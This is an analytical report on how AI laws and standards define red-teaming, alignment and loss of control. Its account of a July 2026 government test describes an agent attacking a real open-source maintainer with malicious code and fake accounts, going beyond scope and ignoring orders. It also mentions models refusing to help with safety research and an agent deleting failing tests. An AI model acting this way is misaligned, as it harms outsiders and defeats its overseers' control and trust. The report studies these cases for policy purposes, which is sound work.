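| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers | harmful capabilities, outputs and infrastructure threats | none required | none required |
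| AI 600-1 | NIST AI staff | harmful behaviour and weak safeguards | none required | further analysis before managers use the results |
| UK institute's account | government researchers | dangerous capabilities and ways past safeguards | the institute tests other organisations' models | at the institute's discretion |

### Colorado's defence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and it offered them a defence if the attorney general sued. To use the defence, a company had to discover and cure a violation. It could discover the violation through user feedback, an internal review, or "adversarial testing or red teaming", as those terms "are defined or used by" NIST. The company also had to comply with a recognised framework for managing AI risk, and it carried the burden of proving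 that it met these conditions.

Suppose an employer in Denver uses a language model to score job applications. It hires a vendor, whose two testers spend two days submitting 600 invented applications to a copy of the system. They find that the system scores applicants lower when their CVs mention a disability. The employer corrects the fault and later cites the test in its defence.

The test easily meets NIST's definition of AI red-teaming, because it was a structured search for flaws in a controlled environment. It does not meet NIST's definition of a red team exercise, because the testers did not simulate an attack on the employer, and examining one piece of software falls far short of a comprehensive assessment of an organisation's security. It might meet the UK institute's description if the testers were two specialists in employment discrimination trying to defeat the system's safeguards,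 but not if they were two junior staff working through a list of prompts.

Only NIST's definitions counted in Colorado, but NIST has published both security and AI definitions of "red-teaming". A court would probably have preferred the AI definition in a case about AI. But the governor signed the act in May 2024, two months before NIST finished the publication that contains that definition. A court that read the reference as fixed at enactment would have had to work with the security definitions and NIST's drafts. The clause omits the words "latest version", although the act uses them a few lines later for NIST's risk framework.

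The present tense of "defined or used" makes a dynamic reading more natural, but that creates difficulties of its own:

- If NIST revised its definition to require independent testers, a test by the employer's own staff might stop counting, without any vote in Colorado. The clause does not specify whether the definition in force on the day of the test or on the day of the lawsuit applies.
- If NIST withdrew the definition, the company would have to find another. NIST does withdraw such texts: in July 2019 it archived NIST's *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* (2013) in favour of a new version. A withdrawal without a replacement would leave only the ways in which NIST uses the term elsewhere.
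- If NIST never settles on one meaning, each side can pick the publication that suits it. The words "or used" make this easier, because they extend the reference from formal definitions to any document in which the agency mentions red-teaming.

The third difficulty existed when the act passed and has grown since. In a pilot study published in November 2025, NIST (2025) treated red-teaming as one of three types of test, alongside "model testing" and "field testing". Some exercises that meet the glossary's definition might fall under one of the other two types.

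Despite these problems, the meaning of "red teaming" would rarely have decided a case. The act let the attorney general write rules on the requirements for the defence, and those rules could have named a single NIST document. A company whose test did not qualify as red-teaming could also have argued that the test was part of an "internal review process", which the act accepted on the same terms and did not define. The defence also required compliance with a risk framework, such as NIST's together with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and this condition was harder to meet.

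Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so no court had to consider any of this. The new statute contains neither the red-teaming defence nor any mention of NIST. Instead, if a company can still cure a violation, the attorney general must notify it and may sue only if it fails to cure the violation within 60 days. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this chance, and the provision expires in 2030.

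There is no sign that the unsettled definition caused the repeal. Besides the complaints about the act's burdens, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) points to a federal lawsuit by xAI. But the change removed both the definition and the old defence's incentive for a company to look for its own violations. Under the new defence, a company can wait for a letter from the attorney general.

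### Texas and the European Union

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has a similar defence but, unlike Colorado's law, does not refer to a definition. A company is not liable if it discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Because the word "including" makes red-teaming only one example of testing, the Denver employer's test would count in Texas whatever it was called.

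The next part of the Texas defence does refer to NIST. A company that finds a violation through an internal review must also substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or with another recognised framework. This condition doesn't apply to companies that find violations by testing, so a company with no risk framework has a reason to describe a routine internal check as a test.

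Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must conduct and document "adversarial testing" to identify and reduce those risks. The Act does not define the term, but an annex gives red-teaming as an example, and a recital allows both internal and independent external testing. More of the standard comes from the requirement that the evaluation as a whole follow protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". A two-day prompt test might have met that standard in 2023 but fail it now, even though the text has not changed. This leaves providers uncertain, because they have to judge what the state of the art requires.

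The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further on independence. Companies that sign it agree to use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to use a licensed outside organisation for the checking.

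### What companies do under the name

Michael Feffer and colleagues made the first broad comparison of how red-teaming is done in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They gathered public information about recent exercises, most of them by companies, and surveyed research on red-teaming and related methods such as penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a system. They compared how each exercise defined its task, who took part, what was tested and what happened to the results.

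The exercises differed on almost every point. Their purpose was often vague. Some teams tested a bare model and others a finished product, and the testers ranged from specialists to crowd workers and other AI models. There was no common practice for disclosing the results or fixing the problems found. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red-teaming is a useful umbrella term, but that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". Their evidence is limited because companies may do more careful work that they never publish. It also predates most of the laws discussed here.

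Singh and colleagues later found that "red-teaming" was still used loosely, both for company safety teams and for public events where anyone could question a model. Vendors use the term just as loosely. Mindgard, which sells such tests, describes red teams as trying to break a model "in every way possible", from harmful outputs to leaks of private data, which no two-day test could do.

### Is a loose definition a fault?

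One argument for a loose definition is that red-teaming methods are still new. A statute that fixed the practice of 2022 would have required crowd workers to send insults to chatbots, and would have barely applied to AI agents that use software on their own. IAPS (2024), a think tank, advised NIST to write guidelines about the outcomes an evaluation should achieve and to avoid prescribing technical methods. A broad definition also covers harms that the security definition leaves out. The employer's system discriminated, for example, and an attacker hired to break into the company's network would not have looked for that.

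The case against is that a company can comply cheaply. Suppose that the vendor's 600 applications had turned up nothing, and that the fault in fact appears in one application out of every 1,000. If the testers chose their applications at random, the chance of missing it was:

0.999^600 ≈ 0.55

The test would probably have missed the fault, but the employer could still have told customers and regulators that it had red-teamed the system. Skilled testers would improve the odds by concentrating on likely weaknesses, but the order's definition does not require skill. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft adds that testers may lack the time, resources and expertise of a real attacker, and that a model trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply once someone rephrases them.

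The objection is weaker against the Colorado and Texas laws, which gave credit only for violations that a company had found, so a perfunctory test that found none earned no credit. A loose definition does more damage where the law requires the testing itself, as Article 55 does. A legislature can protect the quality of those tests without fixing the method in law. It can specify who must do the testing, how much access and time they must get, and who must receive the results, and leave the techniques to guidance that an agency can revise. On the choice of testers, IAPS argued that outside scrutiny gives the public more reliable information than a developer's in-house red-teaming.

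## "Alignment" and the phrases laws use instead

Legislators wrote "red-teaming" into law before its meaning had settled, but they have mostly kept "alignment" out. American laws on frontier models instead describe particular failures, such as a model evading its developer's control. Those descriptions have gaps, and a British government test exposed one in July 2026.

### Instructions, intentions and values

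*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern behind "alignment" to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people should make sure a machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". It also cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who in 2020 distinguished five things an AI system might be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values.

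A user's instructions, the user's intentions and the values most people hold can conflict. If a programmer tells a coding agent to make every test pass and the agent deletes the tests that fail, it has followed the instruction but not the intention. If the programmer is building a website to defraud pensioners and the agent does the job well, it has followed the intention but not the values most people hold.

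In the narrowest sense of "alignment", a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) calls this the "prosaic" view. It suits people who want a dependable tool, and it makes aligning a system the same work as making it better at those tasks.

Government testers and many safety researchers prefer to define alignment by intentions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes it as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which includes respecting the limits it has been given. An earlier AISI report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues), refers to systems that "reliably follow intended goals". The researchers tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants. They confirmed no sabotage, but two Claude models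 often refused to take part in some of the research. A refusal is a failure on the prosaic view, but it could be a success if alignment means acting on good values.

In its broadest sense, "alignment" refers to human values. The Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, call for highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour align with human values. In guidance quoted by *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, IBM similarly counts an agent's action as misaligned if it conflicts with relevant human values, ethical considerations, guidelines or policies. It gives the biased selection of tools as an example. Google's 2024 safety framework, quoted in the same study, associates misaligned AI with systems "acting adversarially against humans", a much narrower category.

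### What the official documents define

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 30 governments support, defined alignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions or values. It added that these could be those of developers, operators, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The definition therefore leaves open whether a system should follow intentions or values, and whose. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), still pairs "human values and intentions" in its glossary when it explains how developers train models on human feedback.

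*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges more openly that the definitions in use are not all compatible. It settles on "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as a description of what most researchers do, because scientists do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's models have. The passage is almost unchanged from *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). More than 100 people from companies, governments and universities contributed to the 2026 edition, and its steering committee included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum.

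Standards bodies have mostly defined terms related to alignment rather than alignment itself. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety and reliability, but not alignment. ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary that SC 42 published in 2022, defines "controllability" but not alignment. A system is controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. SC 42 developed this idea in a 2024 technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, which covers matters such as observing the system's state and handing control from one party to another.

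A program can be controllable without being aligned, for example if it behaves badly but has a working off switch. It can also be aligned but not controllable, if it always does what its owner wants and nobody can stop it. Controllability is much easier to write into a standard because an engineer can test an off switch without deciding what the owner intended.

Official texts set different thresholds for "loss of control" and controllability, although the terms sound like opposites. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the 2026 safety report uses "loss of control" for cases where at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control can be very costly. A brief lapse that an operator ends by switching off a machine would not qualify.

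### From "human control" to "its frontier developer"

One of the dangers listed in Executive Order 14110 was "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The phrase combined an outcome, humans losing control, with a method, deception, but California's SB 53 separated the two.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of "catastrophic risk", which lists a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one of the causes. The order had referred to human control in general, while SB 53 specifies control by the model's developer or user.

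The method went into the definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. a "loss of control" that kills or injures someone
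4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The deception clause excludes deceptive conduct in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exception, a company that tested its model for deception would have to report each test that elicited it.

The FRONTIER Act repeats most of this. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the control clause refers to a model "evading control of such developer or a user", and the deception clause differs from California's by only a few words. The sponsors made one substantial change to the incident definition by removing the requirement of death or injury from the clauses on model weights and loss of control, so the theft of a model would be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

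That change makes the meaning of "loss of control" more important, and neither text defines the phrase. In California its meaning rarely matters, because the injury requirement already excludes most cases. Under the federal bill, whether a company had to report would depend only on how the phrase was interpreted.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act uses the word "alignment" in Recital 110, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a risk that international work has identified. The recital does not define the term, and no duty in the Act depends on it.

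The safety chapter of the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which applies to providers of models with systemic risk, names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The chapter describes this risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists "misalignment with human intent or values" among the possible causes, alongside deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. An appendix on what models tend to do lists misalignment with intent separately from misalignment with values.

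Nine independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the chapter: Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Yoshua Bengio, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Marietje Schaake, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel. They revised it over several drafts in response to comments from companies, civil society and member states. Some had helped develop the vocabulary used in AI research. Bengio and Privitera worked on the International AI Safety Report, and Anderljung was the first author of the 2023 paper that defined frontier models by their danger.

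The code can use a term as loose as "misalignment" because a signatory has to consider misalignment alongside other sources of risk when assessing its model, but doesn't have to decide whether the model is "aligned" as a matter of law. The code's definition of loss of control is wider than the one in the safety report, because a developer could lose the ability to *reliably* direct a model that it can still switch off.

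### The July 2026 test

In late July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise, and nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's filters against cyber misuse. The agents did not break out of the environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI did not detect them until 28 July. It stopped all the runs within about an hour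 of the alert.

Whether this was misalignment depends partly on the definition. The agent was pursuing its assigned task and broke no literal instruction, since AISI had not told it to avoid social engineering or stay off the open internet. But it clearly did not act as AISI intended, and few people's values would permit deceiving a volunteer programmer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) uses a more concrete term, "unsanctioned actions", for conduct beyond the intended scope of the evaluation.

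Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the maintainer as a simulated part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether better information would have stopped the attack. They replayed the episode in a simulation and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with all 16. When they instead asked the model directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added an explicit order not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

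Other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their behavior, though its size depended on how the researchers phrased the question. This gap matters for any legal test of alignment because a company could have asked Mythos 5 what it thought of the attack, received the right answers and reported that the model was aligned.

### Would the incident be reportable?

Suppose that Mythos 5 was trained with more than 10^26 operations, so that both texts would cover it, and that the FRONTIER Act was already in force. Applying the two definitions to the attack on the open-source project gives these results:

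| Kind of incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights | no: the weights were not involved | no, for the same reason |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | no: AISI found no harm | no, for the same reason |
| Loss of control | no: nobody was injured | unclear: no injury needed, but the term has no definition |
| Deception of the developer | no: the target was a maintainer | no, for the same reason |

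The deception clause is the closest in purpose, but its wording does not cover this case. It requires deception "against the frontier developer" that subverts the developer's own controls or monitoring. The maintainer had no connection with Anthropic, and Anthropic's filters were off by agreement. Deceiving a third party therefore does not count, whether in an evaluation or in ordinary use.

The exception for evaluations probably makes no difference. AISI designed the exercise to measure hacking ability on a simulated network, not to test whether an agent would deceive its developer. If the other elements had been present, Anthropic would have had a weak argument that the exception applied.

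Even deceiving AISI itself would not have triggered the clause, because AISI was the model's user, not its developer. If Anthropic had run the same exercise and the agent had hidden its activity from Anthropic's monitors, the clause might well have applied. This is odd, because both texts define catastrophic risk to include evading the control of a developer *or user*, while the incident definition covers only the developer. The federal bill copies this mismatch.

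Under the catastrophic-risk definition, an attempt to plant malicious code is plausibly a "cyberattack", and there was little human supervision, since AISI had no monitoring built to watch the runs live. But the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and AISI has published nothing to suggest that this project could have caused losses on that scale. The risk must also come from the developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Under both texts, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation is not deployment, so a lawyer would have to argue that outside testing is part of development.

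Whether AISI lost control under the FRONTIER Act depends on which meaning of "loss of control" a court adopts. Under the safety report's meaning, AISI never lost control, because it ended the runs quickly once it knew about them. The ISO/IEC idea of controllability also suggests that AISI kept control, because a human could intervene and did. The EU code's wording suggests that AISI did lose control, because for three days it was not reliably directing what its agents did. A court could reasonably adopt any of these meanings, so a company deciding whether to file a report would have to guess which one applies.

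Little information was lost in this case, because AISI published an account on 4 August and neither text stops a developer from reporting voluntarily. SB 53 also lets members of the public file reports. The gap would matter more if a company found similar conduct in its own tests and preferred not to disclose it. The Record reported that this and similar disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards.

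### Should the law define alignment?

The best reason to leave the term out of a statute is that none of the available definitions is suitable. If a statute defined alignment as behaving as intended, it would be hard to distinguish from reliability, which Bengio and colleagues define as consistently performing an intended function. An ordinary software bug would then count as misalignment, while a model that did what a poisoner asked would not. If the statute referred to human values instead, officials or judges would have to choose which values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an argument that alignment methods can also be used for censorship and manipulation, which is a fair reason to worry about who might choose the values.

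Safety engineers have a related objection. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment is a requirement about a system's purpose, whereas safety concerns the harm it may cause. It adds that developers who confuse the two can present a system as safe because it meets its purpose. A law that required alignment could encourage that confusion.

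No one could yet enforce such a duty with confidence either, because misalignment is much harder to prove than a reported death or a stolen file. In an account of its tests of three Anthropic models, AISI calls evaluations for misalignment "nascent", because they have to establish what a model will do given the chance, not just what it can do.

The argument against leaving the term "alignment" out of a law is that a list of specific failures covers only those its drafters imagined. California's drafters had in mind a model tricking the company that built it. In the July test, a model tricked a stranger in order to finish its task, while stating in its reasoning that the stranger was not real. This matched no clause in SB 53, but researchers recognised it as a serious failure and investigated it because they had the broader concept of alignment.

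That is a good argument for keeping the concept in research and in risk assessments, as the EU code does, but it does not show that a reporting duty should depend on it. Legislators could close the gap by requiring companies to report when an AI agent takes harmful action that neither its developer nor its user authorised against people outside its task. The clause would need a threshold of seriousness, or companies would have to report every unwanted email an agent sends. But courts would not have to decide what the model intended or whose values it should have followed.

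Two earlier American texts, SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act, had similar wording. Both counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if it increased the risk of critical harm. This wording at least covered conduct aimed at third parties. But AISI had requested the task and not the method, so Anthropic could have argued that the wording did or did not apply. The required link to critical harm might also have excluded the incident.

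New York dropped the phrase when it adopted California's wording. Gluck finds that the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are now identical, and that Illinois has largely followed them. The substitute phrases are spreading by the same route as the 10^26 threshold, but the laws provide fewer ways to revise them. California's yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer, but not the definition of an incident. New York's financial regulator could perhaps clarify "loss of control" by rulemaking. The FRONTIER Act's section on rulemaking gives the Under Secretary no express power to do so.

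The bill's sponsors could not have accounted for the July test, because they introduced the bill five days before AISI discovered what its agents were doing. If they reintroduce it in the next Congress, they could define loss of control and extend the deception clause to users and third parties. Either change would take a few words, but the bill would then no longer match the state laws.

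## The European committee that writes standards for the AI Act

In the cases so far, legislators adopted words or numbers that others had already written. The EU did the reverse for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In 2024 it enacted general requirements in the AI Act and left much of their technical meaning to a committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which was still drafting its standards. Article 9, for example, requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but does not set an acceptable level.

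### From a request to a presumption

Since 1985 the EU has limited many of its product-safety laws to "essential requirements" and left the details to harmonised standards. For the AI Act, the procedure has six steps:

1. The European Commission sends the standards bodies a request. It did so in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. A timeline from the Council of the EU gives April 2025 as the first deadline. A new request in 2025 moved it to August 2026.
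2. JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, assigns each standard to one of its five working groups. Experts draft the text there and decide by consensus.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text. Since October 2025 JTC 21 has been able to skip this step if the enquiry vote is positive.
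5. The Commission compares the standard with the Act and with its own request.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

The citation is a static reference to a dated edition. If JTC 21 revises a standard, the new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and cited it too. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

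In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers but do not vote or draft. For other products the Commission has often hired consultants to assess standards, but for AI it relies on its own staff. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and the way the standards fitted together. The Commission says it has no power to change the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. This limits what its review can achieve where a requirement is as open as "acceptable".

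### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the experts, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else was in the room. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore made its own list. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added others from colleagues' posts and conference profiles. They found 143 people:

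| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies, including four each at Microsoft and IBM. A large company can join the national standards body in every country where it has an office. One unnamed expert recalled hearing people from seven countries give much the same opinion, and later realising that they all had the same line manager.

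The list is incomplete, since the Commission estimated that more than 200 experts were involved. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect bias in what people report about themselves, but the count may overstate the consultants' share because consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee.

JTC 21 ran its own survey in March 2025. According to the Commission's reply, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. This may be compatible with Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, despite the apparent conflict. If the consultants described themselves as independent, those figures would put corporate employees at 38 per cent and everyone else at 62. The Commission doesn't explain in its reply how the survey classified consultants, and outsiders can't check because the results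 are on a platform that requires a login.

A head count is also a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. National committees decide how their countries vote. In France, more than half of the committee came from industry and 4 per cent from civil society. In the United Kingdom, whose standards body still belongs to CEN and CENELEC, civil society had two of 89 members. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee.

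Better research on participation is scarce. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2004 study of ISO, the international standards organisation, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations made up 3 per cent. The group found no newer figures for ISO or its electrical counterpart, the IEC.

The Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that industry supplied most participants, and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. There is a good argument for that, because companies know how their systems work and will have to apply the standards. The Commission also refused to extend the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because they would shut out any company that sells AI systems. That is a sound reason not to exclude people, but it doesn't rule out requiring them to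 disclose their employers and clients, which Corporate Europe Observatory also wants. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website and a newsletter that has about 500 subscribers. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, conceded that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups "mobilise everything they can".

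### What a seat costs

Experts usually pay for their own travel, and they normally have to pay a membership fee to join a national delegation. The time required is a greater burden than the money. One expert from a non-profit organisation waited nine months to get access to the documents.

EU law guarantees four interests a role in setting standards: small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. The EU helps fund an organisation for each. On average, Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million a year, the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000. This money pays for work on all standards, from toys to machinery. The Commission's evaluation found that it covers most of the groups' costs.

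None of the four categories is for human rights organisations, although, according to researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Rights groups such as Equinet and 5Rights take part, but without the same guaranteed status.

According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), the four funded organisations can observe any technical committee, join any working group as experts, and comment during the enquiry and the formal vote. They can't vote, but some have more influence than this suggests. Small Business Standards, for example, chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, and the chair judges whether the group has reached consensus.

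The October 2025 shortcut weakens the right to comment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a draft skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next edition. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, but a delayed comment is much less useful to a group without a vote, because companies will already have built their procedures around the first edition.

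### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation using the standard, and the effect can be good or bad. Article 3(2) of the AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

Suppose that a company sells software that watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags suspected cheating, a use that the Act treats as high-risk. The software monitors 200,000 exams a year and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of them. One in a hundred of the students it wrongly flags brings a claim, which costs the company €5,000:

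200,000 × 0.005 = 1,000 wrong accusations

1,000 × 0.01 × €5,000 = €50,000

Having a person check every flag before the university sees it would cost €300,000, six times as much as the claims it could prevent. Financially, the check is a bad investment for the company, which might also see skipping it as an opportunity to grow faster.

Under the Act's definition, the €50,000 is irrelevant, and the company could not defend the 1,000 accusations by pointing out that few students sue. It has to estimate how likely a false accusation is and what it does to a student, who may fail the exam or lose a university place. It also has to find out whether the software flags some students more often, such as those with involuntary movements. It must then reduce these risks through the system's design, as far as is technically feasible. It might not need to check every flag, since a stricter threshold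 for flagging could also reduce the errors.

The two approaches can overlap. A company can make protecting students one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires an assessment of a system's impact on individuals and society. But the ISO definition lets the organisation choose its objectives, while the AI Act specifies health, safety and fundamental rights.

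European standards often begin as international ones. CEN adopted about 35 per cent of its standards directly from ISO or IEC texts, and CENELEC adopted 81 per cent. Agreements between the organisations give international work priority where it meets European legal needs. The ISO definition of risk could easily have entered the AI standards this way. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody in SC 42, the international AI subcommittee, had challenged the definition until JTC 21 looked at it with a regulation in mind.

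JTC 21 rejected the ISO definition of risk for its risk management standard, prEN 18228, which went to enquiry as a draft in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, and says the standard is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The draft mentions ISO 31000 only in an informative annex. It also takes its definition of "AI system" from the Act. SC 42's vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, instead refers to an "engineered system" with "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD has since dropped.

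The legislature left the committee to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the committee's draft leaves that decision to providers, who must set their own objective criteria. No single limit would suit both an exam-monitoring system and a surgical robot, which is a fair reason not to set one. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that standards should not define fundamental rights at all. According to *Standardised bias?*, the committee faces a dilemma because it arguably lacks the legitimacy to settle such questions itself and may be unable to find a consensus among groups with opposing interests.

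The drawback is that two companies could sell the same exam software, set different limits on false accusations and both follow the standard. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in European standard-setting, warned that a company could meet every requirement and still cause harm.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The same disagreement about risk delayed the standard on quality management. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and correcting faults. According to the expert who sat on both committees, large technology companies and American participants pushed hard to use ISO/IEC 42001 for this. That would have suited companies already following ISO/IEC 42001, since they could have used one system for both the ISO standard and the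 Act.

Hallensleben objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The Commission examined the standard and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it uses "risk" in the other sense. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing the rest. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard, also edited the European one. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

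The resulting standard, EN 18286, separates the two kinds of risk. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces part of the October 2025 draft, which has one clause on risks to how the quality management system functions and another on risks in developing the product. At the exam software company, a shortage of trained auditors would fall under the first clause and the wrongly accused students under the second. Many of the general terms still come from ISO's common text for management systems. An annex shows which clauses correspond to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows that standard does not have to start again.

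A year was a long time to spend on a definition, but changing it later would probably have been more disruptive. By then, providers would have built their risk files around their own objectives, and the Commission would have had to withdraw a cited standard to correct those files.

### How late standards moved the law

EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the procedure. Despite the shortcut, it had a formal vote, which closed in June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The standard mainly covers Article 17, so a provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity on cybersecurity or logging, for example. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) therefore exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything".

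| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | quality management | cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | risk management | sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | cybersecurity | sent to enquiry in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | logging | sent to enquiry in May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |

The logging standard should have reached its enquiry in February 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, so it was about 15 months late.

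The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. By late 2025 it was clear that most of the standards would not be ready in time. The Commission then proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission wanted the duties to begin only once standards and other support were available. The proposal also set December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates for the duties to begin.

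Parliament and the Council dropped the link to the standards and made those final dates the starting dates: 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. Its recitals attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" partly to the delayed standards and to member states' delays in setting up their national authorities.

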